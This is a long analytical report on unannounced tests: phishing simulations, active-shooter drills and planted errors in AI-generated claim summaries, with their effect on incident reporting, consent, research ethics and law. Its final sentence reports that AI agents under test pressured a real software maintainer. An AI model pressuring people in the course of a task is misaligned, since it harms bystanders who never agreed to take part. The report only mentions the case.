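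Some accounts become public only because the tester regrets what happened. Matt Linton, a security specialist who once worked on phishing tests at NASA, told Mint that he had offered staff a chance to win a trip to the last Space Shuttle launch. One of them cried when they learned it was a test.

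## Do surprise tests weaken the reporting of real incidents?

UC Santa Cruz's fake Ebola alert raised the worry that people would hesitate over the next real one. Surprise tests could harm the reporting of real incidents in three ways. Staff may assume a real incident is a test and ignore it. They may hide their mistakes for fear of blame. Or they may report so many tests that the people handling the reports overlook a real incident. Researchers have good data on how many reports tests generate, but very little on whether tests make people ignore incidents or hide mistakes.

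### Taking a real failure for a test

Suppose a claims handler notices twelve errors in AI summaries each year, one real and eleven planted by exercise staff. Each error then has about an 8% chance of being real.

Whether the handler still has a reason to report depends on how much time a report takes and how much it saves. Suppose a report takes ten minutes to write, and early warning of a real error saves colleagues 90 minutes of corrections. Reporting is clearly worthwhile without the exercises, but with them the expected saving falls to 90/12, or 7.5 minutes, which is less than the report takes to write. A handler who reasons this way will stop reporting, and the office will not hear about the real error.

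In general, if p is the probability that the error is real, R the value the handler places on reporting a real error, T the value of reporting a planted one, and c the cost of a report, then

value of reporting = p × R + (1 − p) × T − c

The handler above assumed that T was zero. If the office requires reports of both tests and real incidents, and gives the same thanks and credit for each, T equals R and the value becomes R − c. The probability drops out, so the handler has nothing to gain by guessing whether an incident is a test. People are likewise supposed to leave the building when a fire alarm sounds, whether or not it is a drill.

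The 8% figure also probably overstates the problem, because some correct summaries look wrong too. If the handler sees twelve of those a year, only one suspicious summary in 13 contains a real error even without exercises. Adding eleven planted errors lowers this to one in 24. The exercises then roughly halve the chance that a suspicious summary contains a real error, and the handler was already used to reports that came to nothing.

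If every exercise were announced, staff would know that any error outside an exercise was real. Telling them that exercises will happen, but not when, is fairer than secrecy, but then they know that any error they see may be a test. Complete secrecy avoids this problem only until the first debrief, when staff learn that unannounced exercises take place.

Survivors of the shooting at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, California, have described this kind of confusion. Two attackers killed 14 people and wounded 22 there on 2 December 2015. The Police Foundation's *Bringing Calm to Chaos* (2016), a review for the US Justice Department, reports that some people with active-shooter training, including some who had trained in the same room, at first took the attack for another exercise. Elsewhere in the centre, where staff had drills every month or so, a nurse filmed the police running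 towards the building. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Bernardino shooting* (2015), she texted her husband "Drill started", and later "Well it's real". The Columbian's *Watch over us* describes another employee who thought the fire alarm was a drill until she went downstairs and saw two bodies.

These accounts show that drills can lead people to mistake real danger for a drill, but not how often this happens or whether anyone died as a result. Several people in the room thought the shots were fireworks, so people also find harmless explanations that have nothing to do with drills. Once the trained staff realised the attack was real, they did what they had learned and got out. It is also unclear whether the earlier drills were unannounced, though the Police Foundation recommends against surprise active-shooter training for the public.

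The employee who went downstairs had obeyed the alarm even though she thought it was a drill, which took her towards the bodies. A rule to act the same way in drills and real incidents helps only if the action it requires is the right one. For claims handlers, the rule should be to report the error and hold the decision until someone answers.

### Hiding mistakes for fear of blame

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security authority, is a prominent critic of phishing tests. Its guidance for medium-sized and large organisations, *Phishing attacks*, states that simulations erode trust between employees and the security team, and that "employees who are afraid for their jobs will not report mistakes". It also argues that organisations encourage people to keep quiet when they appear to value having no reported problems. Employers should therefore count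 how many people report a fake email as well as how many click. An NCSC technical director known as "Dave C", quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, wants security teams to thank people who quickly admit clicking on a malicious link.

The advice is sensible, but the guidance gives no figures on how tests affect trust or reporting. CREST noted that some such claims, including the claim that simulated phishing reduces long-term reporting, "have not been directly tested". Its own experiment did not measure willingness to report.

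The agency also criticises click rates, and this criticism has much better support. In ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*, an NCSC researcher called "Kate R" says that an employer can get any click rate it wants by changing the emails. The San Diego trial confirmed that the choice of lure strongly affects how many people click.

The argument about fear applies to blame more than to surprise. An announced test that counted towards staff appraisals could do much more harm to reporting than an unannounced test without penalties. As an alternative to simulations, the NCSC mentions companies that ask staff to write their own phishing emails, perhaps as a friendly competition. Claims handlers could similarly try to write a wrong summary that would fool a colleague.

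In the claims office, fear would probably discourage handlers more from reporting errors they have already acted on than errors they catch in time. A handler who realises on Thursday that Tuesday's payment relied on a wrong date has to admit a mistake, and this report is more urgent because the money may already have gone out. Handlers who know that a supervisor holds back decisions based on planted errors also have an excuse to stay silent, since the error may have been a test and the supervisor may have stopped the payment.

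### Fifteen months of reports at one company

*Phishing in Organizations* provides the most detailed evidence on whether staff keep reporting while their employer tests them. Between July 2019 and October 2020, a large logistics, transport and finance company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, mostly at random times. It also added a button to their email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees knew that the company sometimes ran phishing exercises, but did not know about the study. The company had planned a ninth email that posed as a message from the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused confusion.

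The company randomly assigned half the participants to see a training page if they fell for a fake email, for example by entering a password. This group fell for 2,730 emails, 27% more than the 2,155 in the group without the page. It also clicked more often (3,593 times compared with 3,087). A false sense of security may explain the result. Among survey respondents who remembered the page, 43% said that it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This is weak evidence, since only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey. But the belief that the company was protecting them resembles the handler's hope that a supervisor has stopped the payment.

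The results for reporting were more encouraging. Reporting did not slow down over the 15 months. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

A phishing campaign usually reaches many people, and one quick report can be enough to stop it. The researchers estimate that if 100 employees received the same scam, between eight and 25 would report it. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 57% with eight reports (1 − 0.9⁸) and 93% with 25. The chance of at least one report within half an hour is at least 94%. An AI fault that corrupts hundreds of summaries would probably also be reported, even if most handlers who saw it didn't report it. A wrong date in a single summary is less likely to be reported, because only one handler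 may ever see it.

The steady total also came from a minority of the staff, the 4,260 participants (29%) who reported anything. Office workers who used computers every day reported 22% of the fake emails they received, while branch staff who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%. A claims office that counted only the total number of reports could fail to notice that a whole team never sends any.

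*Phishing in Organizations* puts the average accuracy of employees' reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Much of that accuracy comes from reports of the test emails themselves. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages, 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, and 1,289 (18%) concerned phishing or other malicious emails. An office that included reports of planted errors in its accuracy figure would similarly overstate how often handlers' reports of real problems were correct.

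The trial offers some support for thanking people who report emails. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious or simulated email went on to report more. However, the researchers moved some people who were meant to receive confirmations into the comparison group because they had reported only legitimate emails. These people may have been infrequent reporters anyway, so the real effect could be smaller.

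The trial provides less evidence on whether fear stops people from reporting. Among participants who fell for a fake email and saw no training page, 6% reported it immediately, and nearly all of those ticked a box saying they had opened the link or attachment. Most of the other 94% presumably never realised they had been fooled, but that group would also include anyone too afraid to admit it, and the data don't distinguish between them.

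The trial also cannot show whether tests reduce the reporting of real attacks, because every participant received tests. Another 6,300 employees who had the reporting button but were not in the experiment made about 60 reports of non-test emails per 100 people, compared with 23 per 100 among participants. This gap is consistent with tests crowding out other reports, but the company did not randomly assign people to the two groups for this comparison. Office workers reported almost three times as many fake emails as branch staff, so a different mix of jobs could explain the whole gap.

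### Too many reports to handle

*An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that employees of a large bank reported between January 2022 and April 2023. In both organisations, tests made up a substantial share of the reports.

| What employees reported | Logistics and finance company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own tests | 61% | 23% |
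| Malicious emails | 7% | 26% |
| Spam or other unwanted emails | 13% | 13% |
| Harmless emails | 19% | 35% |
| Unclear | – | 3% |

At the logistics and finance company, software sorted most of the reports. IT staff had to judge only 689 of the 7,191 reports that did not concern tests, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the software 50 times. The workload was therefore manageable, but the software could have wrongly dismissed a real attack without anyone noticing.

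Random timing also helped by spreading the reports of tests over 15 months, at about 25 a day. Participants reported 9.4% of the fake emails, so if the company had sent one to all 14,733 of them at once, it could have expected nearly 1,400 reports, including 400 to 550 in the first half hour. Reports of a real attack at the same time would have been much harder to find among them.

The bank concentrated its tests in two weeks of November 2022, when it sent fake emails to a randomly chosen half of its roughly 60,000 employees. Reports of malicious emails did not increase afterwards, but reports of harmless ones seemed to. The tests also prompted reports from people who had not reported anything before. Reporting a harmless email makes extra work for the employee as well as for the security team. The bank's reporting button moved the email to the deleted items, so an employee who had reported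 a genuine request had to retrieve it before acting on it.

Reports of malicious emails did not noticeably fall either, which is mildly reassuring. But nobody knows how many malicious emails reached staff in those weeks, so the share they reported could have risen or fallen. Because employees were chosen at random to receive the fake emails, Doing and colleagues could have compared their reporting with that of employees who received none. They did not, and their analysis did not link reports to individuals.

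On Google's security blog, Matt Linton, who regretted offering NASA staff a fake trip to a Space Shuttle launch, argues against surprise tests. US government rules require Google to run phishing tests every year. Linton wants to replace them with drills in which the email begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email" and asks the recipient to report it. The security team would record how many people reported the email, how long the first report took, and how many reports had arrived after one, four, eight and 24 hours.

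A drill that asks everyone to send a report gives people practice in reporting but does not measure how vigilant they normally are. It may also generate more reports than a surprise test, but responders know exactly what these reports look like and can filter them out.

Linton supports only part of his case with data. He says that tests have flooded responders with "thousands of needless reports" and made employees feel tricked, but he publishes no figures for either claim. The first is plausible for a large employer that tests everyone at once. He also compares phishing tests to early surprise fire drills, which he says were more likely to injure people than to improve their chances of survival, but he gives no figures for this either.

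Google cites a study with 14,000 participants, evidently *Phishing in Organizations*, to support the claim that phishing tests are counterproductive. The harm found in that trial came from a training page, not from the tests, which everyone received. The trial also found that reporting remained useful in a company that ran tests. Employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails in the last five months of the trial. The researchers searched for similar messages and identified 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails.

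Responders can also lose time by mistaking a test for a real attack, as the officer did in Hawaii. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) describes how this happened to the US Democratic National Committee in August 2018. The security company Lookout found a fake login page for the party's voter database. The company hosting the page suspended the account, and the committee contacted the authorities. According to Vice's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves*, the committee also locked voter-file accounts across the country, which disrupted some canvassing and phone calls less than three months before the midterm elections.

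The phishing page belonged to a contractor that the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to run a test. Bob Lord, the Democratic National Committee's security chief, told CyberScoop that neither the committee nor its suppliers had authorised it. The Michigan party's chairman defended testing but conceded "our misstep", according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says 'Hacking Attempt' Was Just a Phishing Test*. Lord also supported phishing tests, as long as the testers notify other relevant parties. The Michigan party could have told the committee's security team without warning the people it meant to test.

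The same applies to a claims office that asks handlers to report every error. Handlers no longer have to guess which errors are real, but responders have to find out. If 300 handlers each report one real error and eleven planted ones a year, 3,300 of the 3,600 reports will concern tests. At ten minutes each, responders would spend 550 hours a year investigating errors that their colleagues had planted. Worse, they might start to assume that every report is a test and overlook the real errors that handlers had reported.

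Responders therefore need a list of planted errors that they can check within seconds. The list should identify the exact error as well as the claim file, because a summary with a planted wrong date may also contain a real mistake. If the handler reports something that isn't on the list, the responder should treat it as real. The handler also needs a quick answer, since a claimant may be waiting.

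### Designing a study of AI error reporting

No published study appears to have compared how staff report real incidents with and without surprise tests. For AI errors, such a study would have to measure two things separately:

share of errors reported = share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose handlers without exercises notice 30% of real errors and report 90% of those, so the office hears about 27%. With exercises, they might notice 50% but report only 70% of those, so the office would hear about 35%, even though handlers had become less willing to report. If exercises raised the share noticed only to 35%, with the same 70% reporting rate, the office would hear about 24.5%, which is less than without exercises.

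Real errors are hard to count because nobody knows about the ones that everyone missed. The office could check a random sample of summaries against the original files, but if the assistant makes a serious error in one summary in 1,000, somebody would have to read about 1,000 files to find one. A fault that affects many summaries at once takes less work to study. If a bad update garbles 400 dates, engineers can later list the affected summaries and see which handlers corrected the date, which reported it and which did neither.

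Researchers could also use planted errors to imitate real ones. They would randomly divide a large insurer's offices into two groups and run surprise exercises in one group for six months. Then they would plant the same kind of error in both groups. Handlers in the offices without exercises would have little reason to suspect a test, so they should respond as they would to a real error. Assigning whole offices rather than individual handlers would make handlers in the other group less likely to hear about the exercises.

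The researchers would need about 170 noticed errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of noticed errors that handlers report, at the usual 5% significance level. If handlers noticed half of the errors, each group would need at least 340 handlers with one error each, and more if colleagues in the same office tend to behave alike.

The researchers would have to record when each handler saw the error, whether they corrected it, and whether they reported it before or after approving the claim. They would also have to record how long responders took to classify each report and whether they dismissed any real error as a test. An anonymous survey could then ask handlers who had noticed the error but not reported it whether they had thought it was a test, feared blame or been too busy.

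## Consent and the rules on deceiving people in tests

A university team that planted errors in insurance offices would normally have to explain to an ethics committee why it needed to deceive the handlers. An insurer could plant the same errors as a management exercise without asking anyone, although the handlers would be deceived in the same way.

Asking people for consent to a test can defeat it, because the request warns them. *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, by Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, describes the same conflict in research on scam emails. An ethical experiment must not expose participants to any risk, but the precautions can change how they perceive the experiment, which can make it a less accurate measure of how often a real attack would succeed.

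An employee's consent may also mean little, because a handler who declines has to refuse the person who sets their pay. A laboratory volunteer who walks out loses only a small payment.

### Research ethics

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong summarises the psychologist Diana Baumrind's 1985 case against deceiving research participants. She argued that deception prevents truly informed consent, fails to respect people's dignity, may upset them and makes them distrustful. The American Psychological Association (APA) is more moderate. Its ethics code allows deception under certain conditions, which Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reproduces for its own researchers.

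The deception must have significant scientific, educational or applied value, and there must be no feasible way to get the result without it. A claims office could meet this condition if it wanted to measure how often handlers miss errors on an ordinary day. An exercise intended only as training would be harder to justify, because handlers can practise on summaries labelled as faulty, and no trial has shown that surprise teaches them more.

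The code also forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. This rule would prohibit the hospital drills with staged gunmen, but not a wrong date in a summary. Psychologists must also explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when they finish collecting data, and let participants withdraw their data.

Another APA rule, which fits the workplace more closely, allows psychologists to study job or organisational effectiveness without informed consent if the research is unlikely to cause distress or harm, puts nobody's employability at risk and protects confidentiality. A covert exercise could qualify if managers never learned which employees missed which failures, but not if the results fed into appraisals.

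Resnik and Finn's *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018) argues that researchers may send people fake scam emails without their informed consent if they minimise the risks, protect confidentiality and privacy, let people opt out before the study begins, and debrief them afterwards. Offering the opt-out also gives everyone general notice of the study.

Finn and Jakobsson had earlier questioned whether researchers should always debrief participants. Their *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments* draws on experience of running such experiments and reviewing them for an ethics committee. *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, a blog post from the internet research centre CAIDA, quotes their view that "the right to know the truth is not a recognized absolute right". They ask whether a debrief is appropriate when people met the fake email in ordinary life, since someone who deleted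 it without a thought might be upset only by learning that it was an experiment. This argument is weaker in an office, where colleagues will talk and a handler who believed a false summary needs to be told that it was false.

### Where workplace exercises escape review

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. They mainly cover studies that the federal government conducts or funds. If an insurer pays for its own exercise to learn about its own staff, the exercise falls outside the rules on both counts. The APA code does not bind the insurer's managers either, unless they are psychologists subject to it.

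The exemption makes some sense, since an employer could hardly run a business if it needed a committee's approval every time it checked someone's work. But it depends on why the organisation collects the results, which makes no difference to the person it deceives. An insurer could apply the research standards voluntarily by giving the plan to someone outside the claims department who can reject it. The reviewer would ask whether the insurer could learn the same thing from an announced exercise.

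### Substitutes for individual consent

The office could tell handlers once a year that it plants errors in AI summaries, and ask for their consent. They would need to know what kinds of error to expect, what the software records and what happens to people who miss one. In Schwab and colleagues' experiment, prior consent made an imaginary phishing campaign more acceptable, though not by enough to offset the effect of punishment.

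Agreement means more if people can refuse, but refusals may distort the result. Suppose 60 of 300 handlers decline, and those 60 would have missed half of the planted errors, while the other 240 miss 30%. The office would measure a failure rate of 30%, although the true rate for all 300 is 34%. Most managers could accept that error. The office could therefore offer a real choice, provided that an outside body handles the refusals and managers don't see the names. If most of the staff declined, the result would be a poor measure of the whole office, but management would learn that most staff were unwilling to take part in its plan.

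Staff representatives can refuse with less fear than an individual handler. They can negotiate limits, such as a ban on using the results for discipline, without knowing the dates of the exercises. However, representatives agree on behalf of a majority, and a handler who strongly objects to being deceived has still not consented. Many workplaces have no union or elected council.

A right to suspend exercises, like the one Hunter and colleagues propose for doctors, protects people at a bad moment. If handlers could rule out planted errors for an afternoon and always got the same reply, they could use this right without learning whether an exercise was under way. But a handler can't postpone every exercise indefinitely, so the right to suspend doesn't replace the right to refuse.

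The APA's deadline for debriefing would let an office wait until a six-month programme ended, which is too long for a handler who believes a false date and may use it again. The office could tell each handler immediately that the date was false and hold the full debrief later. A debrief can correct the false belief and explain why the office tested people, but by then anyone who would have refused has already been tested.

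The APA's right to withdraw data can distort the results if people use it after learning how they did. If 30 of 100 handlers miss an error and half of those 30 withdraw, the failure rate falls from 30% to 15 out of 85, or 18%. Deleting everyone's name avoids this. The software could show each handler the correct date, then keep only the team, the type of error and whether the handler caught it. In a team of three, colleagues could still guess who missed the error, so the office should combine small teams.

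### Rules that require or encourage surprise tests

FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, originally required testers to carry out an "unannounced spear phishing exercise" on a cloud company's system administrators, as MeriTalk reported. FedRAMP (2022) still made phishing a mandatory part of penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break into a system. The company's security team had to let the fake emails through its filters, so some insiders knew about the test.

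The 2022 guidance included several protections that research ethics would require. Anyone who fell for the email was supposed to immediately see a page that revealed the test and explained how to recognise phishing. The testers had to destroy any passwords they captured and report roles or totals without names. But they had to be able to link each visit to a particular user, and they could run the test through the company's existing phishing programme. So an employer could still have the names that the testers left out of their report.

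It is unclear whether FedRAMP's new rulebook, issued in June 2026, keeps the phishing requirement. Its rule on penetration testing, in *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, does not mention phishing and leaves the scope and frequency of tests open. The rule refers companies to *Vulnerability Detection and Response*, which becomes compulsory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. The 2022 guidance is not on FedRAMP's list of older documents kept for reference only (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP does not appear to have announced that it has abolished the phishing test.

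Other American authorities recommend such tests without requiring them. The health department's *Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices*, a voluntary guide for hospitals and clinics, recommends simulated phishing. Federal rules on health-record security require staff training but don't specify fake emails. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions no-notice attempts to trick staff as one kind of practical exercise, in an optional addition to its rules on security training.

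The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law, may matter more for a large European insurer. Regulators select financial companies that must undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years, and the staff who defend those systems are not supposed to know about the tests. The law is a precedent for secrecy approved by a regulator, but it concerns cyberattacks and does not give an insurer general permission to give its claims handlers false information.

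### Rules that limit surprise

In Germany, a works council, the elected body that represents a site's employees, could stop an exercise before it starts. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical devices designed to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Software that records which handler accepted which false summary would almost certainly count. The council's claim would be weaker if the software stored only totals for a large group. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

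The council doesn't need to know the date of each exercise. It could sign an agreement that covers the types of error and the storage of results, bans using those results against anyone, and leaves the timing to management.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is a doubtful basis for recording how employees perform, because the European data protection authorities consider it unlikely that workers can freely refuse their employer. Employers usually need another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs staff's interests. They must also collect no more data than they need and tell people what they collect and why. A general notice can do this without giving the dates of tests, but a secret programme that logged every handler's mistakes would be hard to defend.

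The strictest notice rules cover American schools. Texas requires schools to tell participants the date, content and tone of an active-shooter exercise in advance, and whether it will imitate a real shooting. Immediately before it begins, schools must also announce over the loudspeaker that it is only an exercise. Illinois requires schools to tell staff and students before holding a lockdown drill with the police, forbids simulations that mimic a shooting, and lets parents keep their children out of the drills.

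These laws don't apply to an insurance office, but they may be a useful model because they regulate what a drill contains as well as who hears about it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with over-reliance, applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on their output automatically, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation could use an unannounced drill to check whether its overseers catch errors, but it could also use an announced exercise or an audit of past decisions.

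Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before putting a high-risk AI system into use at the workplace. This duty concerns the system itself and doesn't explicitly require employers to announce planted errors. It also doesn't give workers a veto.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

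The claims assistant may never fall under these duties. The Act's list of high-risk systems covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, and a tool that summarizes claim files for a handler does neither. The list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If the insurer used an AI system to judge how carefully each handler read, the exercise could involve a high-risk system even though the assistant was not one.

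The method exercise staff use to plant errors could matter too. Users of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, and giving the system a hidden command to mislead doctors would probably violate those instructions. Editing the output afterwards seems safer because it leaves the system as the provider supplied it.

The Act is much stricter about testing certain high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market. Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules don't cover drills with a tool already in use, but the second condition would suit them well.

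### Claimants and patients

Staff can at least bargain over an exercise, but the claimants whose files it uses usually don't know about it. It can delay their claims even if handlers catch every error. If the office processes 2,000 claims a week and alters one summary in twenty, the supervisor has to hold back 100 decisions a week for checking. An hour's delay hardly matters, but several days could matter a great deal to someone with a flooded kitchen. A patient waiting for a doctor's reply may have even less time.

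The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, adds a further difficulty because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. An office that deliberately changes the date of a real person's burst pipe for an exercise creates false data about that person. It could argue that it corrects the error before anyone acts on it, but a regulator might not accept this, particularly if the false date had already reached a surveyor.

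Nobody is in a good position to consent for the claimants. Staff representatives speak only for the staff, and customers would be unlikely to understand from a line about "quality testing" in the insurance contract that the insurer might falsify their files. Using invented claims would avoid the problem, because they contain no real person's data and delay no real payment.

### The Linux patches

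In August 2020, Kangjie Lu and Qiushi Wu of the University of Minnesota tested whether they could slip security flaws into Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. Under false names, they emailed a few small patches to the maintainers, the programmers who review changes. Each was meant to look like a fix for a minor bug while introducing a flaw. If a maintainer approved a patch by email, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw immediately and supply a correct version before the code entered Linux.

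The researchers did not ask anyone for consent, and they did not seek ethics approval beforehand because they regarded the study as research on a process. The university's review board later agreed that it was not research on human subjects. That conclusion is hard to accept, since the experiment depended on whether particular people would be fooled and took up their time without their knowledge.

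The dispute became public in April 2021, after another student in the group submitted patches that maintainers considered worthless. The student said they came from a new tool for analysing code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment. He wrote that "our community does not appreciate being experimented on" and stopped accepting contributions from the university. The maintainers had been deceived once, so they were ready to suspect that poor work was a test. A claims handler might react the same way after a surprise exercise.

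Maintainers then rechecked more than 400 earlier contributions from the university and found most of them sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. An advisory board of the Linux Foundation, which supports the project, concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored all the flawed patches sent under false names. The precautions seem to have kept the flaws out of Linux, but they did not protect the maintainers' time or the reputation of other programmers at the university.

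The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission and for a trusted agent, without warning the patch reviewers. The leaders could also have announced that such tests might happen during the year and let maintainers opt out. Such an announcement would have made the reviewers somewhat more suspicious, but they were already supposed to check patches from strangers for flaws.

Tests of AI systems can also affect people who aren't involved in them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents under test had pressured a real software maintainer.
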